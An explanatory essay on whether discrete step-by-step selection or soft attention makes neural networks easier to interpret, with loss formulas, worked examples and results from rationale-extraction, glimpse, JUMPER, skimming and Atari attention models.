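# Discrete step-by-step selection and soft attention: which makes a neural network easier to interpret?

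## Soft weighting and discrete choice: how each works

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from examples. Attention is the part of the network that determines how much each piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, contributes to the output. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced its most common form in 2014 for machine translation, and today's large language models use designs derived from it.

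In soft attention, the common form, the network gives every piece of the input a weight. The weights sum to one, and the next stage receives the weighted average of all the pieces. In discrete selection, which many papers call hard attention, the network picks one piece or a subset and passes on only that. Sequential selection is a series of such picks, each of which can depend on the earlier ones.

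Both mechanisms produce something a person can inspect. If a soft-attention translator puts most of its weight on "chien" while it outputs "dog", the weights seem to explain the output. If a model instead selects "chien" and discards everything else, the selection seems to explain the output more clearly. Whether it does depends on how the two designs work and on what "interpretable" means, since the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

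### One task, two mechanisms

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) introduces a small task that isolates the difference. Each input is a mosaic of several segments. One segment, the foreground, alone determines the label, and the others are background. The training data contain the mosaics and their labels but do not identify the foreground segment. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) builds a version of the task from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each mosaic might contain one picture of a car, plane or bird and four pictures from the other seven categories.

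Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the task is "cartoon-like". Real photographs rarely put all the evidence in one patch. But because the task is artificial, the experimenter knows which segment should count and can check whether the model found it.

A model for this task has two parts. The selector gives each segment a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The predictor takes whatever the selector hands on and turns it into a probability for each label. (When the input is text, researchers call the piece that a selector keeps a rationale.)

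With soft attention, the predictor receives a blend of all the segments. Softmax weights can become very small but never reach zero, so every segment contributes at least a little. Discrete selection gives the predictor a single whole segment. The model usually samples that segment according to the weights during training, and usually picks the one with the highest score afterwards.

The same weight can therefore mean two things. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built discrete and soft versions of an image captioner. They interpreted the weight on an image location as either the probability that it is the right place to focus for the next word or its share in a mixture. A location with a weight of 0.4 is picked two times in five in the discrete version and makes up 40% of the mixture in the soft version.

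### Three training losses

Training lowers a number called the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A model that is certain and right has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability of the correct label falls. In what follows, aⱼ is the weight on segment j, xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the segment, and p(y | x) is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label y when it receives x. Three losses are in common use, and they differ in where the averaging happens.

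The soft loss averages the segments first and runs the predictor once on the result:

Soft loss = −log p(y | Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ)

The hard loss runs the predictor on each segment separately and averages the losses:

Hard loss = −Σⱼ aⱼ log p(y | xⱼ)

That sum is what one would pay on average by drawing a single segment according to the weights, and in practice training usually makes one draw instead of computing the whole sum. The marginal-likelihood loss also runs the predictor on every segment, but averages the probabilities and takes the logarithm afterwards:

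Marginal-likelihood loss = −log Σⱼ aⱼ p(y | xⱼ)

If exactly one segment generated the label, the standard objective is the marginal-likelihood loss, which measures how probable the correct label is under the whole model, including its random choice of segment. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes the other two losses as ways to avoid it. The hard loss is never smaller than the marginal-likelihood loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Reducing the hard loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the marginal-likelihood loss, but the two may be far apart.

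The soft loss has no such fixed relation to the marginal-likelihood loss. Deng and colleagues prove that the probabilities used in the two losses differ by no more than a bound on the predictor's curvature, so they are close when the predictor is nearly linear in the weights but can differ widely otherwise. All three losses coincide when the selector puts all its weight on one segment.

Soft attention is popular largely because it requires less computation. It runs the predictor once per input, however many segments there are, while the full marginal-likelihood sum requires one run per segment. For a sequence of picks, the number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Vashisht and Ramaswamy give the example of a five-word caption for an image with 196 locations, which has 196⁵ possible sequences, or about 290 billion.

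In much of this work, "hard attention" refers to a way of training a model, while elsewhere it refers to what the model does when it runs. These can differ, since Vashisht and Ramaswamy note that one can train a model under one loss and run it in the manner of another. For example, someone could train a model with soft attention and then force it to pick its top segment, but its predictor would then receive single segments after learning only from blends. Interpretation depends on how the model runs, so a model selects discretely if its predictor receives only the selected parts.

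### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, car and plane, and a mosaic whose foreground segment shows a car. The selector gives that segment a weight of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over the background. Suppose also that the predictor is already very good and is linear, so evidence shrinks in proportion to its weight. At full weight, a car photograph adds 10 to the logit for "car" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), and background photographs add 0. With two classes, a logit of z gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

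Under soft attention, the blend has a logit of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the probability of "car" is 0.982 and the loss is 0.018, close to the minimum of zero.

The hard loss computes a loss for each segment, then averages the losses using the weights. On the car photograph the logit is 10, so the probability is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. On a background photograph the logit is 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The weighted average is about 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416. The marginal-likelihood loss instead averages the probabilities, which gives about 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and then takes the negative logarithm of that average, about 0.357.

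If the predictor is twice as confident, so that a car photograph adds 20, the soft loss drops to 0.0003. The hard and marginal-likelihood losses stay at 0.416 and 0.357, because they come from the chance of selecting a different segment. Only a larger weight on the right segment can lower them. With the original logit of 10, the three losses change with that weight as follows.

| Weight on the true segment | Soft loss | Hard loss | Marginal-likelihood loss |
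|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (uniform over five segments) | 0.127 | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.416 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

When the predictor receives a background photograph, it can do no better than an even guess, because the same frogs and ships appear alongside both cars and planes. Learning to answer "car" would help on this mosaic but hurt on those that contain planes. Vashisht and Ramaswamy argue more generally that, for any single mosaic, some predictor can bring any of the three losses near zero. Averaged over the whole population of mosaics, however, the hard and marginal-likelihood losses stay above zero whenever the weight on the true segment is less than one.

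The two losses also put different pressure on the selector. At a weight of 0.2, the soft loss falls at a rate of 1.19 per unit of extra weight on the car. The rate drops to 0.18 at a weight of 0.4 and to 0.001 at 0.9, where training barely sharpens the selection further. The hard loss falls at a rate of 0.69 at every weight.

Soft attention can therefore succeed without committing to a segment, unlike the other two. This describes only what each loss permits. Deng and colleagues observe that soft weights often sharpen during training. A high floor on the hard loss does not guarantee a good selection either, because training can get stuck at a high loss with the selector fixed on the wrong segment. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found such selectors when they compared the three losses.

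The soft loss does not require the true segment to have the largest weight. In the example, the whole 0.6 could go to a single photograph of a frog and the loss would still be 0.018. Pandey and colleagues trained soft models on artificial data, with points in a plane for segments, nine segments to a mosaic and three classes. They got models with 100% accuracy in which the true segment scored highest only about 67% of the time. In one of these, the selector in effect treated one of the three foreground classes as background, yet the resulting blends were distinctive enough for the predictor to sort them perfectly. A simple, correct selector and predictor existed for that data set, but training did not find them. They remark that the attention map of such a model might give a patch of blue sky as the reason for the label "dog". They built these cases to show that the failure can happen, so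 the 67% does not show how common it is in practice.

### Choices over time

Many models make a series of choices, and the terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system on rewards for good outcomes. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example, an image classifier that never receives the whole image at full resolution. At each step it receives a glimpse, a patch around one location that can be sharp at the centre and coarser further out. It merges the glimpse into its state, a list of numbers that summarises all its input so far. From the state it computes a policy, a probability distribution over its possible next choices. The choice it draws from that distribution, here the coordinates of the next glimpse, is called the action.

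After the last glimpse, the classifier outputs a label, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. There is no separate reward for each glimpse, so the training signal does not directly indicate whether a particular glimpse helped.

The coordinates in this model are continuous numbers, so "discrete" is a slightly loose description. The model counts as discrete here because it passes one glimpse forward at each step, and the classifier has to act on that partial view. Mnih and colleagues also tried a fixed set of locations but had difficulty learning policies over more than 25 of them.

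A model can also make a discrete choice about when to stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2016) built *ReasoNet*, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. At every step, it draws a yes-or-no value from a termination gate. If the value is yes, it answers; otherwise it goes over the passage again and updates its state, for at most five steps in the experiments on news articles. The model reads the passage with ordinary soft attention, and the decision to stop is the only discrete part.

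A model can work step by step without making discrete choices. The soft version of Xu and colleagues' captioner changes its weights with every word, based on the words it has already produced, but never discards any part of the image. A language model that writes out its reasoning combines discrete actions with soft attention. It draws each word from a policy, which is a discrete action, but uses soft attention to compute that policy. If people find a stepwise model easier to follow, the reason may be the steps, the discarding, or both.

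### Why a pick blocks the gradient

The usual way to train a network is gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This only works if small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the loss. Soft attention meets this condition. For example, raising the weight on the car from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the logit from 4.0 to 4.1 and lowers the loss from 0.0181 to 0.0164.

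Taking the maximum leaves the selector without a useful gradient. Suppose the car has a weight of 0.40 and the next-highest weight is 0.35. If the car's weight rises to 0.41, the model still picks the car, the predictor receives the same input, and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient that reaches the selector is zero. The pick changes only at a tie, where the loss can jump, and there is no gradient at a jump.

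Random sampling has the same problem. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, explain that adding a particular kind of noise to each log-probability and picking the option with the highest total produces a random draw. If the noise is held fixed, the draw is again a maximum, with the same flat stretches and sudden jumps. This also applies to a randomly drawn stop signal, which is why Shen and colleagues could not train their termination gate by ordinary means.

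The hard loss varies smoothly with the weights, but the single draw makes training difficult. With five segments, a computer can evaluate every term of the loss and differentiate the sum. It cannot do this with 290 billion sequences, so training must either estimate the slope from a few draws or replace the pick with a differentiable approximation, called a relaxation. The REINFORCE rule takes the first approach, making sampled choices more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

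### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often judge explanations without stating which quality they are judging. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model was right. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a program's forecast of reoffending and assumes the accompanying explanation is the program's actual reasoning.

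Whether soft weights are faithful depends on how one interprets them, as the car example shows. The model put 0.6 of its weight on background photographs that added nothing to the logit, and 0.4 on the segment that supplied all of it. These weights record exactly what went into the blend, but they are badly misleading if read as shares of responsibility for the logit.

Faithfulness also differs from focusing on the correct segment, which is what Pandey and colleagues' 67% measures. If a model picks the wrong segment, an accurate report of that choice is still faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with human annotations of what ought to matter, since such a test rewards explanations for matching human expectations, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful. They also argue that a model designed to be "inherently interpretable" still has to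 be tested for faithfulness. This applies to discrete selectors as much as to attention maps. Because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes, they would grade faithfulness by degree instead of as pass or fail.

An intermediate step is legible if a person can understand it without further analysis. The term has become common in work on chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 by whether a person could follow the text, regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. Confused reasoning can be legible, and so can text that gives no clue to the final answer. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read fails on legibility but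 can still get full marks for coverage once translated. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also treat readable language and faithfulness as separate conditions, and hold that readable text helps only if it matches the computation the model performed.

The two mechanisms differ in legibility because of how they are built. A person can look at the photograph or sentence that discrete selection picks, whereas soft attention might produce a weighted average of five photographs' feature vectors, which a person can't look at, even though the list of weights behind it is easy to read.

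The remaining sense is whether an explanation lets a person predict the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this called forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. People see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's output. Suppose the explanation for the car mosaic points to the frog. If the model selects discretely, a person would expect it to do no better than chance, and would be right, since the predictor received only the frog and gives each class 50%. If the model is soft and has 0.6 of its weight on the frog, that expectation would be wrong, because the model predicts "car" with 98% confidence.

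Being able to predict a model is different from doing one's own job better with its help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

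## The case for discrete steps: the answer can use only what was selected

If a model's predictor receives only the selected parts of the input, its answer cannot draw directly on the rest, and the selection is a record of everything the predictor could have used. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this "certification of exclusion", meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call such explanations faithful by construction, because the selected snippet is the only text the predictor gets. They stress that this holds however complex the predictor is.

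Multiplying by zero guarantees that the answer uses only what was selected. The selector outputs a mask, a list with a one for every piece of input it keeps and a zero for every piece it drops. The predictor receives each piece multiplied by its entry in the mask, so a dropped piece becomes zero whatever it contained. Anyone can check that replacing a dropped piece and running the predictor again with the same mask gives exactly the same answer.

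A low soft weight gives no such guarantee, because the predictor can amplify whatever it receives. In the mosaic example, if a car photograph added 50 to the logit at full weight, a weight of only 0.04 would still add 2 and bring the probability of "car" to 0.88.

Jain and colleagues add a second reason to distrust soft weights on text. In most modern text models, the vector at each word's position already contains information from the words around it. Attention weights on these vectors measure the importance of unknown mixtures of words, so displaying them as a heat map over individual words is misleading. A discrete selector that picked among such vectors would lose its guarantee for the same reason. Dropping the vector for "not" has little effect if the vector for "good" already contains the negation. The guarantee therefore requires the selector to pass on raw words or pixels, which the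 predictor then processes from scratch.

As in the mosaic task, a soft model need not give its largest weight to the most informative part. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* offers a reason. A blend lets the predictor use information from several sentences at once, so even the best soft model may give the most weight to a less informative sentence. The best discrete selector always picks the most informative sentence, but the paper's main finding is that training often gets stuck at a worse choice.

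Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that might use a person's gender. If the selected text contains no clue to gender, the predictor could not have used it. But the selector chooses words based on the whole input, so a dropped word can still affect the answer by changing which other words are selected. For example, a selector could drop every gendered word from job applications but keep the sentence about experience for men and the sentence about hobbies for women. The applicant's gender would then change the result even though the predictor never receives it.

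What a design excludes therefore depends on what the selector received before making its selection, as well as on what the predictor received.

### The glimpse model

The image classifier that Mnih and colleagues built in 2014 comes closest to closing both routes. Its first glimpse is at a random location. The model keeps a running summary of its glimpses, called the state. For each later glimpse, a location network uses the state to set the centre of a bell curve, and the model draws the next location from that curve.

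In the simplest experiment, the images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and each glimpse was a patch of 8 by 8, too small to hold a whole digit. With one random glimpse, the model got 42.85% of the test digits wrong. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% of an ordinary network that received the whole image. Six patches cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so the model received less than half of each image.

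The location network receives only the state, and the state contains only earlier glimpses. Pixels outside every patch therefore cannot affect the label or the choice of where to look. If someone changed all of those pixels and reran the model with the same random draws, it would look at the same locations and give the same label.

The guarantee is weaker for larger images, because the model also receives a blurred view of the surroundings. Each glimpse consists of several patches around one point, each twice as wide as the last, and the sensor shrinks the larger ones to 12 by 12 pixels, the size of the smallest. With three patches, the widest is 48 pixels across, so a single glimpse at the centre of a 60-by-60 image covers 64% of it. A four-patch glimpse at the centre of a 100-by-100 image covers 92%. Such a glimpse leaves out mostly fine detail, since only the smallest patch is sharp, and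 it covers 4% of the smaller image and 1.4% of the larger one.

The model had its clearest advantage on these larger images. Mnih and colleagues made 100-by-100 pixel images that each contained one digit and eight fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, the model got 10.83% wrong, against 16.51% for a convolutional network (a standard design for images) that processed the whole picture. So the model did best against the convolutional network when its glimpses excluded less of the image than the phrase "sees only what it selects" suggests.

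The path of glimpses is easy to inspect. Mnih and colleagues drew it over the test images and found that it avoids empty and noisy regions and explores the area around the digit. They also trained a version to catch a falling ball with a paddle in a simple game, rewarding it only for catches. The best model caught the ball about 85% of the time. A video shows that it tracked the ball near the bottom of the screen without having been told to.

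But the path does not show how much each glimpse contributed, because the state merges them all into one list of 256 numbers. If the model labels a 7 as a 1 after six glimpses, the path narrows the cause to six places but does not show which of them led to the error.

### Rationale extraction

The best-known design for text comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still presents it as the standard framework. The 2016 paper's main example is a website's beer reviews, whose writers also rate aspects such as look and smell. If the model predicts five stars for look, it should also select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its rationale.

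The selector reads the review in both directions and gives every word a probability of being kept. In the simpler version, it chooses each word independently. In the second version, an extra recurrent layer carries earlier choices forward, so selection is sequential. The predictor then rates the beer from the kept words alone.

No one marks the right words for training. The selector learns from a cost with three terms:

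Cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y is the true rating, and zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 otherwise. The first term is the squared error of enc(z, x), the predictor's output from the kept words. The second term counts the kept words. The third counts the switches between keeping and dropping, and so penalises scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two penalties. Training minimises the average sum of the three terms over selections drawn from the selector's probabilities.

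Without the length penalty, the selector could keep the whole review. The guarantee about dropped words would still hold, but no words would be dropped. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that selectors of this kind often collapse into keeping everything or nothing.

The penalty for switches matters as much as the one for length. In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set the length weight λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and the switch weight λ₂ to twice that. With λ₁ = 0.0003, a six-word phrase in the middle of a review has a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 for length plus 2 × 0.0006 for its two switches, or 0.0030 in total. Six isolated words involve 12 switches, which raises the penalty to 0.0090. The difference of 0.0060 is large compared with the mean squared error of their best full-text model, 0.0087, so scattered words would have to improve the prediction a lot to be selected.

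The penalties make rationales short and readable, but they also influence which words are selected. If the rating depends on three words in different sentences, the selector incurs an extra penalty for including them all. Jain and colleagues soften the length penalty by applying it only when the selection exceeds a chosen share of the text.

Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence described. They measured precision, the share of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect. For comparison, they trained a soft-attention model and took nearly the same number of its most heavily weighted words.

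| Aspect | Share of words selected | Precision, discrete selector | Precision, soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13–14% | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% |

These figures are for the sequential selector, and the simpler one scored within two points of it. The gap to soft attention is large, but precision measures agreement with human annotators, which is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. The attention model also averaged recurrent states, each of which already mixes several words, so its weights did not apply to single words. Lei and colleagues describe no penalty for length or scatter when training the attention model, so some of the discrete model's advantage may come from its penalties and not from discarding text.

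Their choice of training data helped too. Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%. A model trained on all the reviews could learn to predict the rating for look from a sentence about taste, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Without this step, the selector might choose text about the wrong aspect, and the rationale would still be faithful because the prediction was based on that text.

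The same method also worked for finding similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. A model that kept about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on mean average precision, a standard measure of search quality, slightly above the 53.0 of a model that used the full body of each question. The selected words were therefore enough for the task, although a model that used only the titles scored higher, at 60.0.

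In this design, the dropped words are hidden only from the predictor. The selector reads the whole review in both directions before choosing which words to keep, so any dropped word may have affected the selection. Rewriting the dropped words could therefore change both the rationale and the rating, whereas changing the unvisited pixels in the glimpse model would not alter the run. The dropped words are guaranteed not to affect the rating only if the mask is fixed, and in normal use the mask changes with the text.

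With FRESH, a design by Jain and colleagues, one can know exactly which words the predictor used without having a reliable account of why it received them. One model reads the full text and scores the words, for example by their attention weights. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring phrase, and a separate predictor trains and runs only on those. Jain and colleagues point out that the scores need not faithfully explain the first model.

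Some recent work selects parts of the input without guaranteeing that the answer uses only those parts. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) studies classifiers for microscope slides of tissue, which software divides into many small tiles. The method adds a selector to an existing classifier to find a small set of tiles that meets two conditions. The classifier must assign the label at least a certain probability when given only those tiles, and no more than a second, lower probability when given only the remaining tiles. The paper calls the second condition "exclusion", but the reported prediction still comes from the whole slide, so the remaining tiles may have influenced it even though the selected tiles are enough to produce the label.

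### JUMPER: one decision per text

*JUMPER* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2018) describes a text classifier that reads in order and commits to a label when it has enough evidence. It splits the text at punctuation marks into sub-sentences, and one network turns each sub-sentence into a vector. A recurrent network merges that vector into its state. A policy then assigns a probability to every possible label and to "None", which means no decision yet.

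The label starts as "None" and can change only once. After that change, later sub-sentences cannot alter the answer, so the model can stop reading. If the label never changes, the final answer is "None", which is correct when the text does not contain the information.

Under this rule, a model has to guess if it commits too early and may run out of text if it waits too long, because nothing in the input marks the approaching end. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if the final label is right and 0 otherwise, but isn't told which sub-sentence it should have chosen.

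That reward alone led to hasty decisions early in training. Suppose there are two labels plus "None" and the untrained policy gives all three the same probability. The model then commits to a label at the first sub-sentence two times in three, and by the second it has committed 89% of the time, so it gets little practice with later evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward of 0.05 for each step at which the label was still "None".

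The waiting reward is too small to make stalling worthwhile. Each step of waiting adds 10% less than the one before, so the total can never exceed 0.5, and over five sub-sentences it comes to about 0.2. The model would earn the most on any one text by waiting until the last sub-sentence and then answering, but it cannot identify which sub-sentence is last, and it loses the full reward of 1 if the text ends before it answers.

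Liu and colleagues tested JUMPER on film reviews, news articles and 3,995 Chinese-language cases about workplace injuries. For the injury cases, they report results on two questions: the level of the injury and its identification. Their baselines included a soft self-attention model that received the full text.

| | Film reviews | News topics | Injury level | Injury identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
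| Accuracy, JUMPER | 80.67% | 92.62% | 97.25% | 75.50% |
| Accuracy, soft self-attention | 82.10% | 91.40% | 97.00% | 73.25% |
| Average sub-sentences per text | 2.17 | 3.46 | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Average point of decision | 1.46 | 2.04 | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Text left unread | 32.7% | 41.0% | 33.8% | 41.2% |

JUMPER did worse on film reviews and better on the other three tasks. Its lead on injury level is one text out of 400, and always giving the most common answer would already score about 83% on that task. The savings in reading are also smaller than the percentages suggest. A film review had barely two sub-sentences on average, so leaving a third unread meant skipping less than one. "None" was not a valid answer on film reviews and news, so when JUMPER reached the end of one of these texts without a decision, Liu and colleagues substituted its most probable label.

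Their most direct evidence on interpretability comes from the injury-level task, where the answer is usually in one sentence. They annotated that key sentence in all 400 test texts and checked whether JUMPER made its decision there. JUMPER got both the label and the key sentence right in 97.25% of the texts, compared with 95.50% for soft self-attention, a difference of seven texts. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

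Six of the seven come from texts that the attention model labelled correctly but whose key sentence it missed, which never happened with JUMPER. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how they derived a key sentence from the attention model's weights, and a different rule might have closed or widened the gap.

A better-controlled comparison uses the same network without the one-decision training. Liu and colleagues trained it to answer at the end of the text, then ran it step by step and took the first label it gave. It got both the label and the sentence right in 94.25% of texts, 12 fewer texts than JUMPER. Training on when to decide therefore seems to help, though this baseline had no practice at answering early. The baseline was also slightly more accurate at its first answer (96.00%) than at the end of the text (95.75%). Liu and colleagues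 took this difference, which amounts to one text, as evidence that irrelevant sentences distort what a network has learned from earlier ones.

The sub-sentence at which JUMPER commits to a decision is not necessarily the reason for it. The policy receives the current sub-sentence along with a recurrent state that has taken in all the earlier ones, so a decision made at the third sub-sentence may depend on the first, the third, or both. On the injury-level task, the model read an average of 3.23 of 4.88 sub-sentences, and any of those it read could have influenced the decision.

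JUMPER strictly excludes only the text after its decision. This exclusion is stronger than in Lei and colleagues' model because the unread text can affect neither the label nor the timing of the decision. But how much JUMPER excludes depends on where the key sentence is. If it comes last, JUMPER must read the whole text and excludes nothing, whereas Lei and colleagues' selector could still drop the first nine-tenths.

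Liu and colleagues also highlight individual words inside the chosen sub-sentence, such as "trade commissioner" in an article labelled as business news. They find these words with a heuristic that traces which words supplied the features that most affected the prediction. The prediction may also depend on the other words in the sub-sentence, since the model received those too.

Early decisions can also serve as input to later ones. Each injury case has 15 questions, and one version of JUMPER feeds its answers so far back into the network as plain labels. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 92.42% to 92.65%. But a person can read these labels, unlike a recurrent state, and see which questions the model had already answered when it reached a later one.

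### Stopping early and skimming

Classifiers that can stop reading early predate JUMPER. In *Text Classification*, Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and Gallinari (2011) used reinforcement learning to train one that could move to the next sentence, assign a label or stop. On a collection of Reuters news stories, it read 41% of the sentences on average. It read little of most stories but read a few to the end. It read less when trained on more data.

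This older model is easier to interpret than JUMPER in one respect. It scores each action with a weighted sum of word statistics from the latest sentence and from the average of all sentences so far, so a reader can calculate exactly how much each sentence added to the score. A recurrent state does not allow this.

When a story could have several labels, however, the model read every sentence. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider this normal, because any unread sentence might justify another label. Early stopping excludes text only if the task can be completed without reading everything.

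The model in *Learning to Skim Text* (Yu, Lee and Le, 2017) can skip forward as well as stop. It reads a set number of words or sentences, then draws a jump length from its policy, where a jump of zero means stop. Liu and colleagues object that it is counter-intuitive to skip words without looking at them first. But this makes it easier to rule out the skipped text's influence because, as in the glimpse model, that text can affect neither the answer nor the decision to skip it.

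In one artificial task, the record comes close to a full explanation. The input is a list of 100 numbers, and the first number gives the position of the correct answer. The trained model read an average of 2.2 numbers and was right 98% of the time. A person can follow how the model reads the position, jumps to it and outputs the number there.

Real text leaves more room for interpretation. Yu and colleagues tested their model on passages from children's books, each followed by a sentence with a missing word. The model received that sentence first and then skimmed the passage's 20 sentences. When allowed up to five jumps, it was about three times as fast as a standard recurrent network that read everything. It was also more accurate, at 46.8% against 43.8% when the missing word was a name and 49.3% against 45.3% when it was a common noun.

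In one example, the model had to complete a sentence that calls something a nuisance, and the correct answer was "Christmas". It read a line that calls Christmas a bore, continued through the next few sentences, skipped far ahead, read one more line and stopped. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model began to favour "Christmas" when it read the line about the bore, grew more confident, and then jumped ahead to look for evidence against that answer.

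The list of sentences shows what happened in that run, but the account of growing confidence is a guess. The list would be the same if the model had reached its answer immediately and the later jump had served no purpose. Yu and colleagues also drew the jumps at random when they tested the model, so a second run on the same passage might have read different sentences. Discrete steps record which sentences the model read and in what order, but not what effect each one had.

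A skipped word can still give the rest of the network information if the selector has read it. Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, built a model of how people skip words. Its selector chooses which words to pass to a reader network, which receives a blank vector in place of each skipped word. People can often identify a word from the edge of their vision before they skip it, so Hahn and Keller gave the selector access to the word itself. The selector passed on about 73% of adjectives but only 45% of determiners such as "the", so a blank is more likely to stand for a determiner than for an adjective, other things being equal.

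Hahn and Keller's method did little to train the reader network to use this clue. They first trained it with words blanked out at random, so a blank carried no information about the missing word, then froze it and trained the component that chooses words. Lei and colleagues instead trained the selector and predictor together, so the predictor could learn what the selector's choices signal. *What to Learn, and How* lists this leakage of information as a known risk of joint training. In the extreme case, a selector could encode the answer itself in its choice of words.

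## The case for soft attention: easier to train, and still readable

Soft attention keeps every part of the input and trains by ordinary gradient descent, whereas discrete selection discards part of the input and needs a special method to train its selector. Xu and colleagues trained the soft version of their image captioner by gradient descent, but the discrete version required reinforcement learning.

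Soft attention also suits answers that depend on several parts of the input, such as a film rating based on praise for the acting in one sentence and criticism of the plot in another. It can spread its weight over distant sentences without the penalties that Lei and colleagues' selector incurs. The weights also show how much of the blend comes from each sentence. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 mean that the first sentence makes up three times as much of it as the second, whereas a mask that kept both would give each a one.

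Soft attention helps interpretation only if people can learn something reliable from the attention weights. An agent that plays video games provides some of the best evidence that they can.

### A game-playing agent with soft attention

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that plays Atari games. Like the glimpse model, it works in steps that can depend on earlier ones, but at every step it assigns weights across the whole screen instead of picking one location.

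At each step the agent receives a frame of 210 by 160 pixels. A vision network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each corresponding to a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. For every position, the network outputs a key, which determines how well the position matches a query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Both include a fixed code for the position's location on the screen.

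A second network chooses the moves. It is recurrent, and its state from the previous step determines four queries. The agent compares each query q with the key kᵢ at every position i by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, written q · kᵢ. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the weighted average of the values vᵢ is the answer to the query:

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

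answer = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The second network gets information about the current frame only through the four answers, each a list of 184 numbers. It then outputs a policy over the possible moves.

Mott and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning because its moves are discrete. But its attention is soft, so the gradients from that training flow through the attention weights to both networks. In the glimpse model, gradients can't flow through the choice of location.

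Each query has 72 entries. Eight are compared with the part of the key that describes what is in the frame, and the other 64 with the location code. The score for a position is therefore a "what" score plus a "where" score. If the "where" entries are all zero, the query finds a certain kind of object anywhere on the screen, and the location code in the answer gives its position. If the "what" entries are all zero, the query selects a certain place, whatever is there. A query can also combine the two, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

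Because the two scores are added together, Mott and colleagues could calculate which one contributed more to each weight. In the driving game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them using mainly the "what" score. Another stayed on the road just ahead of the player's car, using mainly the "where" score.

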